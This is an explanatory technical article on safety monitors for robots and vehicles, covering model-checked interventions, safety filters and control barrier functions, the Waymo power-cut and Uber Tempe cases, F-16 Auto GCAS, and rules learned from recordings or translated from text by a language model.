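1. Search again without the permissiveness requirement. If there is still no strategy, the monitor cannot enforce the invariant with the sensors and interventions it has.
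2. If there is a safe strategy, find the states it costs the robot. NuSMV checks EF(s) for each state, to find those the robot can never reach. For the rest it checks AG(EF(s)), to find those the robot can lose later.
3. For each lost state, find the intervention responsible.
4. Decide whether the robot needs the lost states for its work.

The third step uses a formula that NuSMV checks for each warning state w and each intervention i, or combination of interventions, that the strategy applies there:

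EF(w ∧ i) → EF(w ∧ i ∧ EX(EF(s)))

EX means "in at least one next state". The formula requires that if the robot can get into state w with intervention i in effect, there is a way to continue from there to s. If the formula is false, using i in w prevents the robot from reaching s.

Masson tried this on the collision rule with the full stop as the only intervention. The first result was that the robot could never move with a lamp under its sensor, which it has to do to measure one. The second check found 89 states that the robot could lose. A list of 89 states is hard to read, so the tool passes it to z3, a program that simplifies logical formulas. z3 reduced the third step's results to six statements about missing paths. One is that a robot that has stopped beside a lamp can never reach a state without a lamp beside it. Because the lamp does not move, the monitor never releases the brakes.

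This diagnosis indicated that an intervention was missing. The team had already found this by hand, after several rounds of modelling that Masson thinks the tool would have made unnecessary.

The designer can then change one or more of four things:

| What to change | Example | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | A third laser to tell lamps from people | New sensors, and a new model because the states change |
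| Interventions | A restriction on right turns | New actuators or software, or more reliable versions of existing ones |
| Safety requirement | Allowing a tilted box inside the storage area | Less safety |
| Permissiveness requirement | Accepting a permanent stop near a prohibited zone | The robot can do less or needs more human help |

The collision rule needed both a new sensor and a new intervention. Masson usually prefers to relax permissiveness rather than safety, and leaves experts to decide on any change to a safety requirement.

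With custom permissiveness, the designer can relax one task at a time. The mildest option is to redefine the task, for instance from "move" to "move slowly". The designer can also accept that the robot may be unable to do the task after an intervention, as in the prohibited-zone rule. The last resort is to drop the task, which means the robot as designed cannot do it at the required level of safety. Masson recommends taking that result back to the hazard analysis, which may lead to a different design or new operating rules.

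Masson also worked out a method for proposing new interventions but had not yet built a tool for it. The method starts from an ideal intervention that blocks only the step into the catastrophic state. For the KUKA robot's rule about tilted boxes, this intervention would prevent a steep angle while a box is gripped, but allow either condition alone. It would have to control the arm and the gripper jointly and precisely, which Masson considers too complex to rely on, so the method splits it into simpler interventions that each affect one quantity.

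For the tilted box, this produced four candidates: stop the arm from tilting further, tilt it back, stop the gripper from closing, and open the gripper. SMOF found eight safe and permissive strategies with them. Masson then added preconditions to account for the arm's inertia, which left two strategies. One stops the arm from tilting further when it holds a box, and stops the gripper from closing when the arm is already tilted. The other opens the gripper when a box tilts too far, which satisfies the invariant because the robot is no longer gripping the box.

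### When two rules conflict

Dropping the box would violate another of the KUKA robot's rules, which forbids dropping boxes. The search could not detect this conflict because it handles one invariant at a time. The same problem arises with the car that has to brake for the vehicle in front and speed up for the one behind. A model of the front gap does not include the car behind, so each rule is correct in its own model.

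The check only detects a conflict, and the designer still has to resolve it. For the car, one option is to give priority to braking, which leaves the following car responsible for keeping its distance.

The airport robot's designers avoided this conflict by assuming that the robot is not responsible for collisions from behind, so it never has to speed up to get out of the way. Its interventions only slow it down, stop it or restrict its turns, so they do not conflict with one another.

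Merging rules can still reduce permissiveness. The collision strategy is universally permissive on its own, but the complete set of rules cannot be, because it includes the permanent stop near a prohibited zone. The designer therefore has to judge whether the robot can do its work under all the rules together.

### Two cases from public roads

Two companies handled the conflict between safety and availability in opposite ways. Both cases concern a rule for what a vehicle does when it may be in danger, though neither involves an independent monitor like the airport robot's.

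| | Waymo, 2025 | Uber, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Response to uncertainty | Stop and ask for help | Hold back the brakes for one second |
| Mistake the rule was meant to prevent | Entering an unsafe intersection | Braking hard for no reason |
| Person expected to step in | Remote staff | Operator in the driver's seat |

**Waymo in the San Francisco power cut.** On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff before crossing. Waymo introduced these checks early on "out of an abundance of caution". The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many confirmation requests that a backlog formed.

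According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's utilities regulator, the first signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose sharply and answers took longer. A car waits until it gets an answer, so some cars stood still at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that met the regulator's definition, which requires that the car stop for at least two minutes and be unable to proceed without outside help. Waymo points out that some of these stops had other causes, such as congestion. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest.

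SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counted at least 63 retrievals, which fits Waymo's percentage. It also says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that seems to be the number of stops, not of cars. At least three of the cars obstructed emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the power cut. The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

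A model of a single Waymo car would probably have passed the test for universal permissiveness, because from the state "waiting for confirmation" the car can always return to driving if the remote staff answer. But the formula doesn't limit how long the answer may take, and a model of one car leaves out the other cars waiting for the same staff. Suppose the staff can answer 40 requests a minute. Hardly any car waits when 35 requests arrive each minute, but when 60 arrive, the queue grows by 20 every minute, so a car that asks for help after ten minutes waits five minutes for an answer. Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote operators it has for each car.

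Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". This is a fair description of the backlog, but the cars were designed to wait indefinitely for an answer. Waymo can now mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. An alert now warns the company when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Both measures are specific to traffic lights, so another event that confuses many cars at once could still cause a backlog.

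**Uber's suppressed braking.** On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data:

| Time before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 71 km/h | Radar detects her and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
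| 5.2 to 1.5 s | 72 to 70 km/h | The classification changes repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" |
| 1.2 s | 70 km/h | The software predicts a collision and starts suppressing the brakes |
| 0.2 s | 65 km/h | The suppression ends, an alarm sounds and a gradual slowdown begins |
| 0.02 s | 63 km/h | The operator takes hold of the steering wheel |

Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it did not recognise that she was crossing the road. By the time it predicted a collision, it could no longer avoid one within its braking limit of 7 m/s².

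The software then held back the brakes for one second while it checked whether the danger was real, unless the operator took over first. Uber called this "action suppression" and had added it because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car perform extreme manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the suppression began. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact.

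The software was also designed to brake fully only if that could prevent a collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, which made things worse because full braking could have reduced the speed of the impact. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid possible interference between the two radar systems.

The NTSB accepts that briefly suppressing an action may be technically reasonable in an experimental system, where false alarms are expected. But it concluded that ruling out braking when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk. Switching off the factory-fitted system removed another layer of protection.

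The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the delay's effect. The car was about 22 metres from the woman when the software predicted the collision. If it had braked immediately at 7 m/s², under the less restrictive limit on sudden braking that Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at about 37 km/h instead of 63 km/h. At 70 km/h, a car needs about 19 metres more safety margin for each second it spends confirming an alarm.

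After the crash, Uber first shortened the suppression and then removed it. The software now brakes immediately, even if braking can only make the collision less severe. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop, so the result does not show how often the car would brake unnecessarily at the speed it was driving in Tempe.

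## Computing interventions from the robot's dynamics

The rules described so far divide speed and distance into bands, and the monitor reacts the same way throughout a band. A rule that stops the robot one metre from a wall may do so at both 1.4 and 0.2 metres per second, although at the lower speed it needs only 2 centimetres to brake. A safety filter instead uses the robot's equations of motion to calculate, at each instant, whether the robot could still stay out of danger after carrying out the requested command. If not, the filter changes or replaces the command.

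Aerospace engineers call this run time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the central idea with a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so it still satisfies the invariant "do not touch the wall", but no brakes could prevent the crash. The safe set therefore contains only states from which the robot, with the brakes and motors it has, can keep satisfying the invariant forever.

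### Simplex: switching to a backup controller

The Simplex architecture has a main controller that nobody has fully verified, a simpler backup controller, and a decision module that chooses between them. Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs (2022), in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation*, describe one cycle:

1. The main controller requests a command.
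2. The decision module predicts the state the robot would be in one time step later.
3. If that state lies in the safe set, the command goes to the motors unchanged.
4. Otherwise, the backup controller's command goes to the motors instead.

Suppose the airport robot drives towards a wall at 1.4 m/s and the backup controller brakes at 1 m/s², so the robot needs 0.98 metres to stop. The decision module runs every 0.1 seconds, in which the robot covers 0.14 metres. When the robot is 1.20 metres from the wall, its predicted distance at the next step is 1.06 metres, so it may keep its speed. When it is 1.06 metres away, the predicted distance is 0.92 metres, which is too short, so the backup controller brakes. The robot stops 8 centimetres from the wall.

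The main controller can be a neural network or a human pilot, because the decision module checks only its commands. Engineers can also replace the controller without verifying the safety mechanism again. Hobbs and colleagues see this architecture as a near-term route to certification, and ASTM has published a standard for using such architectures in unmanned aircraft.

The designer also has to decide when the main controller gets control back. An unlatched system returns control as soon as the danger condition clears, while a latched system waits for a separate release condition, such as a fixed time, a particular position or a person's approval.

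### Finding the safe set

For a robot approaching a wall, designers can find the safe set from the formula for braking distance. The set is much harder to find when there are more variables, and designers then have two main options.

The designer can calculate the set of safe states before the robot runs and store it, for example as a formula, so that checking a state is quick. However, Hobbs and colleagues note that the calculation can become intractable for complex systems, and that the available methods often find a set much smaller than the true one. The robot then has to avoid some safe states.

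**The decision module can simulate the backup controller.** The designer then only has to identify a small backup set, in which the robot can remain safely for as long as necessary. This could be standstill in a safe place for a ground vehicle, a holding circle for an aeroplane, or a safe orbit for a spacecraft. In every cycle, the module runs the simulation from the predicted state and accepts the command if the simulated robot reaches the backup set without violating the invariant on the way. A few seconds of simulation are enough, because the robot can stay in the backup set afterwards.

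Simulation adapts more easily to a changing environment, since the designer doesn't have to recalculate a whole set when an obstacle moves. But noise and model errors distort the simulation more as the manoeuvre gets longer. The simulation also checks only a finite number of points along the path, so the robot could briefly violate the invariant between two of them unless the designer adds a buffer.

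With this method, even the backup controller can be unverified. It proposes a manoeuvre, and a verified component checks the simulated path. If the backup controller later fails to find a new safe manoeuvre, the robot follows the last one that passed the check.

Simulating a single path assumes that the model is exact. Reachability-based filters instead calculate every state the robot could reach, given bounds on disturbances such as wind or wheel slip, and intervene if any of those states is dangerous. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, explain why this is difficult while the robot is running. The true set of reachable states is usually curved, and the program encloses it in a simpler shape, such as a box. The next step starts from the whole box, including corners the robot can't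 reach, so the error grows and the filter intervenes too early. Tighter shapes reduce the error but usually take too long to calculate on board.

### Control barrier functions

A Simplex monitor does nothing until the last moment and then applies the full backup command. A control barrier function lets a filter intervene earlier and more gently. It is a function h of the robot's state that is zero or positive throughout the safe set and negative outside it. The filter accepts only commands that satisfy

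dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. This limits how fast h may fall. Far inside the safe set h is large, so it may fall quickly. At the boundary h is zero and may not fall at all. If the condition always holds, h can approach zero but never drop below it.

For a robot at distance d from a wall, moving towards it at speed v with brakes that can deliver b, a suitable function is the distance left over after full braking:

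h = d − v²/(2b)

The distance shrinks at rate v, and the speed changes at the commanded acceleration a, so

dh/dt = −v − va/b

Putting this into the condition and solving for a gives the highest acceleration the filter allows while the robot moves towards the wall:

a ≤ b(γh/v − 1)

The following table uses v = 1.4 m/s, b = 1 m/s² and γ = 1 per second.

| Distance to the wall | h | Limit on acceleration | Meaning |
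|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 m | 2.02 m | 0.44 m/s² | The robot may still speed up |
| 2.38 m | 1.40 m | 0 | It may hold its speed |
| 2.00 m | 1.02 m | −0.27 m/s² | It must brake at 0.27 m/s² or more |
| 1.50 m | 0.52 m | −0.63 m/s² | It must brake at 0.63 m/s² or more |
| 0.98 m | 0 | −1.00 m/s² | It must brake fully |

The function h is valid because the limit never requires more than full braking while h is at least zero, so the robot can always meet it. The distance d alone would not work as a barrier function. Its rate of change is −v, which does not contain the acceleration, so a condition on it would not give the filter a limit to apply to the command. Ravaioli and colleagues' software handles such cases with higher-order barrier functions, which are built by taking further derivatives until the command appears.

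The filter then chooses the permitted command closest to the requested one. For a command u, which may include both acceleration and steering, it solves

minimise ‖u − u_requested‖² subject to the barrier condition for each hazard

If the filter controls only acceleration, it outputs the smaller of the requested acceleration and the limit. At 2 metres, it replaces a request to speed up at 0.2 m/s² with braking at 0.27 m/s², but leaves a request to brake at 0.5 m/s² unchanged. If it can also steer, it might combine a slight turn with light braking when that changes the request less than braking alone.

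The designer uses γ to set how early the filter intervenes. With γ = 2, the robot may hold its speed until it is 1.68 metres from the wall. With γ = 0.5, it has to start slowing at 3.78 metres. Both settings intervene earlier than the Simplex monitor, which did not intervene until the robot was about 1 metre from the wall. When Hobbs and colleagues simulated both methods on a vehicle approaching an obstacle, the barrier filters were also slightly more conservative, but their commands changed gradually, while the Simplex versions jumped from full acceleration to full braking.

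### The F-16's ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force has used a system of the Simplex type on F-16 fighters since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, for example because the pilot has passed out. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the predicted path comes within a buffer distance of the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. Once triggered, it holds the manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a course clear of the ground.

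Hobbs and colleagues list its design priorities in order:

| Priority | Examples of requirements |
|---|---|
| 1. Do no harm | Do not activate during aerial refuelling, at very low speed or when a supporting subsystem has failed |
| 2. Do not interfere | Do not activate during landings; let the pilot choose the level of protection or switch the system off |
| 3. Prevent collisions | Recover when the predicted path meets the terrain, and stop as soon as the aircraft is clear |

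Preventing collisions comes last because the system can take control of the aircraft and could therefore crash it. With a faulty navigation unit, for instance, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Pilots could also refuse to use the system. One told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off, and they would then have no protection.

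To avoid needless activations, the developers had to know when a pilot would act without help. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The developers measured how much longer the pilots could have waited and still cleared the ground, and set the threshold at 1.5 seconds. An activation with less time than that remaining does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. For very low flying, pilots can select a mode with smaller buffers and less protection.

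In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS took over, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

In an account written before summer 2022, the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both organisations have an interest in a good record, but when a pilot is unconscious in a dive, there is little doubt that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. The system's reliability is harder to judge because neither account gives the number of needless activations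 or of collisions it failed to prevent.

In September 2026, Aviation Week reported that the US Navy was about to fit it to its Super Hornet and Growler jets. In December 2026, Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported that Israel's defence ministry had signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to fit a system of this kind to its F-16s.

The F-16 is a favourable case for this approach because the ground does not move, a map of it is available in advance, and one manoeuvre is enough. AFRL has also developed a version that prevents collisions between aircraft, and flight-tested it successfully in 2017. According to AFRL, that version lacked only a fast enough, encrypted data link for aircraft to share their position and speed. Without such a link, the system does not have the information it needs for all-round protection. A robot among pedestrians has a similar problem, since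 people do not transmit their positions.

When a monitor covers a second hazard, its designers must also decide which manoeuvre takes priority. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular design that deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would. It might cross the edge of a prohibited area to avoid hitting the ground. An integrated design could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

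### When the model is wrong

Every filter described here relies on a model of how the robot moves. If the floor is wet and the brakes deliver only 0.5 m/s² instead of 1 m/s², the robot from the example needs 1.96 metres to stop from full speed. A Simplex monitor designed for a dry floor brakes about 1 metre from the wall, and the robot hits it at about 1 metre per second. The barrier filter starts to slow the robot 2.38 metres from the wall, and the robot still hits it, but at only about 0.3 metres per second.

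The designer could assume wet-floor braking from the start. With b = 0.5 m/s² in the formula, the robot has to begin slowing 3.36 metres from the wall, about a metre earlier, even when the floor is dry. The designer also has to allow for reaction time, because the formula assumes that commands take effect immediately. At top speed, the robot travels 0.42 metres in the 0.3 seconds assumed for the airport robot's safety margins. Subtracting this from the distance to the wall raises the braking that the filter requires at 2 metres from 0.27 to 0.57 m/s².

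Jäger and colleagues measured how far a real robot can depart from its model. They built a Simplex monitor for a small wheeled robot meant to deliver parcels along pavements. The robot had to stay within 1 metre of its path. They calculated safe sets for different path curvatures in advance, and the monitor combined the sets for the curvature ahead as the robot drove. The team injected faults into the main controller, such as reversing its steering, to provoke interventions.

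In a simulation that used the same equations as the safe sets, predicting one step of 0.05 seconds ahead was enough. In 4,000 runs, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres. The team then tried longer predictions in a more realistic simulation, with wheel slip and sensor noise, and on the real robot. The table gives the largest deviation on circular paths:

| Prediction | Realistic simulation | Real robot |
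|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.50 s | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

A half-second prediction seemed to be enough in the realistic simulation, but it still led to three violations on the real robot. Only the longest prediction kept the robot within 1 metre in every configuration. A longer prediction works like a wider safety margin, because the monitor switches to the backup controller earlier. The team found the necessary length by trial, so the mathematical guarantee applies only to the equations, not to the real robot. Jäger and colleagues propose including wheel slip and motor delays when calculating the safe sets, which could replace this tuning with a proof.

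In another test, a neural network drove the robot along an urban test track, with a prediction horizon of 0.6 seconds. The largest deviation in three runs was 0.41 metres. This is encouraging, but the monitor had to intervene only about once per run, so the test was much milder than those with injected faults.

### Chattering and computing time

Chattering means that a monitor switches rapidly between intervening and not intervening, which wears out motors and makes the ride jerky. An unlatched Simplex monitor is at risk of chattering because it returns control to the main controller as soon as the backup controller has moved the robot away from the boundary. The main controller may then drive straight back towards the boundary. Designers can reduce chattering with a latch, or with hysteresis, which makes the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it.

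Hobbs and colleagues write that barrier filters eliminate chatter because their commands are smooth. Jäger and colleagues disagree, citing 2025 work by Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig, and argue that small fluctuations near the boundary can switch the safety condition on and off repeatedly. The wall example supports their objection. The commands are smooth if the measurements are, but real measurements are noisy. Because the formula divides h by the speed, errors in the measured distance matter more as the robot slows. An error of 1 centimetre changes the permitted acceleration by only 0.007 m/s² at 1.4 metres per second, but by 0.2 m/s² at 0.05 metres per second.

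A monitor can also blend the two controllers, giving the backup controller more weight as the robot approaches the boundary. This avoids abrupt switches, but the average of two safe commands can be dangerous. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the average command sends the robot straight into it. Jäger and colleagues therefore consider blending hard to certify.

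Computing time depends on the robot's equations. If the command enters them linearly, as acceleration does in the wall example, the filter's optimisation is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly and reliably. For other robots, it can be hard to guarantee that the optimisation finishes within one control cycle. Barrier conditions may also conflict, so that no command satisfies all of them, and the designer then needs a backup controller.

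Finding a valid barrier function for a complicated robot with limited motors remains an open problem, according to Jäger and colleagues. Researchers have begun to learn these functions from examples of safe behaviour, but a learned function must still be proved valid.

Jäger and colleagues respond by returning to Simplex and doing the heavy computation in advance. Calculating the safe sets took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each setting of the backup controller. On the robot, each decision then took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, within a 50-millisecond control cycle. The worst case matters more for safety than the average, and the team has not yet explained why it took almost 150 times longer.

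They also tried to make the monitor less restrictive by giving it two backup controllers. The slower one can recover from more states, and the faster one gets the robot back to its path sooner. In simulation, using both let the main controller stray 0.44 metres on average before the monitor intervened, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres with each one alone. The gain is small, and all three violations at the half-second prediction occurred when both controllers were used.

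### Filters compared with discrete rules

A filter restricts the robot less than a rule with fixed thresholds because the filter accounts for the current speed and distance. The airport robot's rule for lamps restricts right turns whenever a lamp is close. A filter could allow a slight right turn while there is still room and tighten the limit as the gap closes. But it would need a reliable measurement of the gap, whereas the rule depends only on whether the zone beside the robot is occupied.

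Another advantage of discrete rules is that SMOF can check whether they always let the robot return to the states its tasks require. A barrier filter changes each command as little as possible, but the robot may never reach its destination. If the main controller keeps requesting a straight line to a point behind a wall, the filter stops the robot safely at the wall, where it stays. A shield also corrects individual commands, but it chooses the corrections using a discrete model instead of equations of motion.

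The filter is also more complex, which makes it harder to trust. It needs an estimate of the robot's full state, a model of its motion and often an optimisation program, and a fault in any of these can make the filter's commands unsafe. A fixed threshold may therefore be the better choice for a slow robot with good brakes and plenty of space. A filter is worth the extra work when the robot has to operate close to its limits, as a fighter aircraft does near the ground.

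The two can also work together. A filter can make small corrections during normal operation, with a simple independent rule as a backup that stops the robot if the distance still becomes too short. The rule's threshold must be closer to the hazard than the distances at which the filter normally operates, or the robot would stop before the filter could help. The threshold must also leave the robot enough room to stop completely.

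## Other sources of rules, and why most are still written by hand

Model checking and safety filters start from a description of how the robot can move. Researchers have also generated rules from risk estimates, recordings of successful runs and written safety instructions.

### Choosing a monitor from a risk model

SMOF treats all physically possible paths to a catastrophic state alike, however unlikely. *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (Gleirscher and Calinescu, 2020) adds probabilities and costs, so a program can look for the monitor that best balances safety against disruption.

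Their example is a work cell in a British factory. An operator puts a part on a workbench, and a stationary robot arm carries it to a spot welder and later brings it back. The factory already had a range finder near the welder and a light barrier at the workbench. Both trigger an emergency stop if somebody comes too close while the machines are running. Gleirscher and Calinescu described four hazards and specified for each how the monitor responds and when work may resume:

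| Hazard | Response | Work resumes when |
|---|---|---|
| The operator and the robot use the workbench at the same time | The robot stops but stays powered | The operator has left the workbench |
| The operator reaches the workbench while the robot is away | The robot limits its force if it brings a part | The operator has left the workbench |
| The operator enters the protected area while a machine is active | The welder switches off and the robot adapts its speed to the operator's distance | The operator has left and acknowledged a notification |
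| The operator is close to the welding spot during work | The welder switches off and the robot stops but stays powered | The operator has left and somebody has reset the cell |

A SMOF rule ends its intervention as soon as the robot leaves the warning state. Here, resuming work is a separate step with its own conditions, and the checker can test whether the cell can finish its job after a hazard.

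The designer enters all this into YAP, a research tool that Gleirscher developed. In YAP, a hazard is inactive, active or mitigated, or has already led to a mishap. For the last hazard in the table, the model assumes a 10% chance that the operator walks in despite knowing that the machines are on. The range finder misses the operator 5% of the time, and an undetected hazard leads to a mishap 20% of the time. Multiplying these figures gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that all three happen. The model also includes scores for the drawbacks of each response. An emergency stop, for example, scores 10 for disruption and 2 for nuisance to the operator.

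YAP turns the description into parts of a Markov decision process, a model in which some steps are choices and others happen with fixed probabilities. PRISM, a model checker for such processes, then searches for a policy, which fixes the choice in every state. The designer could ask for the most productive policy that keeps risk below a limit. PRISM can also check formulas such as

P>p [G ¬mishap]

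which means that the probability of never having a mishap is greater than p. SMOF's formula AG(¬cata) is stricter, because it rules out the catastrophic state altogether.

Gleirscher and Calinescu built seven models, adding one event at a time. The larger ones had about 22,000 states, and PRISM needed at most 54 seconds for a search. For each policy, they calculated the probability of getting from a hazardous state back to a safe one without a mishap. The table gives the average over the hazardous states:

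| Event added to the model | States | Policy chosen for productivity | Policy chosen for the monitor's effectiveness and nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator close to the welding spot | 322 | 100% | 100% |
| Operator in the protected area | 930 | 88% | 98% |
| Injury from welding sparks | 1,088 | 80% | 100% |
| Operator and robot both at the workbench | 7,675 | 100% | 100% |
| Operator at the workbench, robot away | 21,281 | 71% | 100% |
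| Robot touches the operator | 21,965 | 100% | 100% |
| Robot collides harshly with the operator | 21,670 | 72% | 100% |

In four of the seven models, the productive policy left at least one hazardous state from which a mishap was certain. This happened because the search chooses the actions of the operator and the robot as well as the monitor's, and avoiding an accident earns no reward when only productive steps are rewarded. For the last column, only the monitor's actions earned a reward, so the monitor usually acted before the operator could do anything dangerous. The justification is that a monitor reacts much faster than a person, but the 100% figure still depends partly on the operator cooperating.

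SMOF's guarantee is stronger in this respect because it allows for anything the main controller could physically do. Gleirscher and Calinescu acknowledge this weakness in their method and propose modelling the problem as a game against the surroundings. Their probabilities were also best guesses, because the researchers could not collect data in the factory.

At that stage, the policy was not yet a program that could run in the cell. In *Verified Synthesis of Optimal Safety Controllers for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues (2021) translated such policies into code. They ran randomised tests in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the cell, because pandemic restrictions limited access to the real equipment. In the simulation, the monitor could resume normal work by itself once a hazard had passed.

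Gleirscher and Peleska (2021) argue in *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems* that testing remains necessary even after a proof. The design passes through several notations and tools before it runs on the robot, and each step can introduce an error.

### Learning limits from successful runs

A designer who doesn't know which conditions matter can look for them in recordings. Jiang, Elbaum and Detweiler did this in *Reducing Failure Rates of Robotic Systems though Inferred Invariants Monitoring* for a drone that lands on a moving platform. The drone's software consists of more than 30 programs that exchange messages. An engineer would probably check that the drone is above the platform and that the platform isn't moving too fast, but could more easily forget to check that the platform is level or that its position messages arrive on time.

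Their tool starts from templates such as "x is at least c". If the first reading of x is 1, the tool sets c to 1. If a later reading is −1, it lowers c to −1. Other templates limit how fast a quantity changes or how often messages arrive. For some pairs of quantities, the tool draws a polygon around all the combinations recorded so far and enlarges it whenever a new combination falls outside. It also learns separate limits for each flight mode, because conditions that are normal in the air may be wrong during a landing.

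From 83 successful landings, the tool derived 1,059 invariants over 56 variables in just over six minutes. The monitor aborts a landing and starts it again if any of them fails. The researchers then tested the drone under normal conditions and six kinds of disturbance:

| Scenario | Success without monitor | Success with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 35% | 95% |
| Strong wind | 0% | 100% |
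| Another object on the platform | 0% | 100% |
| Platform that tips near its edge | 20% | 80% |
| Delayed position messages | 20% | 80% |
| False positions meant to lure the drone away | 20% | 80% |
| No platform at the reported position | 0% | 100% |

Jiang and colleagues report overall success rates of 23.8% without the monitor and 89.4% with it. The improvement is large, but there were few trials. They report five trials per scenario, but also a rate of 35%, which five trials cannot produce. In two scenarios, success meant refusing to land, so a drone that never landed would have scored 100%.

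The monitor also made landings slower. A successful landing under normal conditions took 62.8 seconds on average instead of 35.5. On the tipping platform it took 146 seconds, with about 16 restarted landings. A drone with little battery left could not make so many attempts.

Learned limits need extensive testing because they are based on what happened in the recorded runs, which may differ from what is physically safe. One of the tilt limits runs from −0.059 to 0.146. A platform doesn't become dangerous at less than half the angle just because it tilts the other way, so the uneven range probably comes from the recorded runs. Such a limit can stop a landing that would have gone well. A limit that is too wide is more dangerous, and one can result from a single successful landing at a risky angle, because the tool widens the limit to include that angle and the monitor accepts it from then on.

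Jiang and colleagues collected 83 runs because more recordings make coincidental limits less likely. But more recordings don't solve the problem of rare hazards. The monitor can detect a hazard missing from the recordings only if the hazard pushes one of the 56 variables outside its usual range. Strong wind did so by changing the relation between the drone's tilt and its acceleration. A hand reaching towards the platform might not change any of the variables until the drone touched the hand.

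The recordings also don't show how to intervene, so people had to choose the response, which was to restart the landing. They also chose the templates and the messages to analyse. The method has been hard to extend. Templates with more than two variables required too much computation except for small groups of messages. *CoMID* (2018), a later method of this kind, was still tested on small programs, with 300 lines of code for a humanoid robot and 1,500 and 4,000 lines for two drones.

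### Translating written rules with language models

Many safety rules already exist as text, in manuals and operating procedures. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, use a language model to translate such text into monitors for laboratory robots. For example, the instructions for hydrochloric acid may include "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations." The model turns this into a form with six fields:

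| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Type of rule | Chemical incompatibility |
| Substances | Hydrochloric acid and sodium hypochlorite |
| Actions it applies to | Pour, transfer, mix |
| Condition | The destination must not already contain an incompatible substance |
| Severity | High |
| Response | Block the action |

A compiler picks a check from a library based on the rule's type and fills in the details from the rule's other fields. The monitor then runs this check before each relevant action.

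The team collected 203 rules from safety manuals, chemical databases and experts, and paraphrased them to get 812 examples. Five people reviewed every example. The team trained a small language model on these examples and tested it on rules from sources it had not seen:

| Source of the monitor's rules | Unsafe events | Unnecessary interventions | Tasks completed | Conditions that match exactly |
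|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple text patterns | 34.2% | 8.3% | 72.4% | 15.8% |
| Language model before training | 39.5% | 11.3% | 69.7% | 11.4% |
| Full system | 23.8% | 6.2% | 81.2% | 23.1% |

The fall from 39.5% to 23.8% is the difference between two sets of generated rules, so it does not measure the benefit of having a monitor over having none. Simple text patterns did better than the untrained model, and the full system did about 10 percentage points better than the patterns.

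Safety improved even though more than three quarters of the conditions failed to match. Yang and colleagues explain that the system mainly has to identify when a rule applies and which substances it concerns. The ready-made check supplies much of the rest, so much of the safety logic still comes from the people who wrote the checks.

A second test replayed 100 scenarios, 70 of them unsafe. The full system caught 41 of the unsafe ones, while monitors built from the human-approved labels caught 54. Both missed the other 16 because the library had no suitable check, such as one that tracks the heat from a chemical reaction. Better translation could catch 13 of the 29 scenarios the full system missed, but catching the rest would require someone to write new checks. All these tests took place in simulation.

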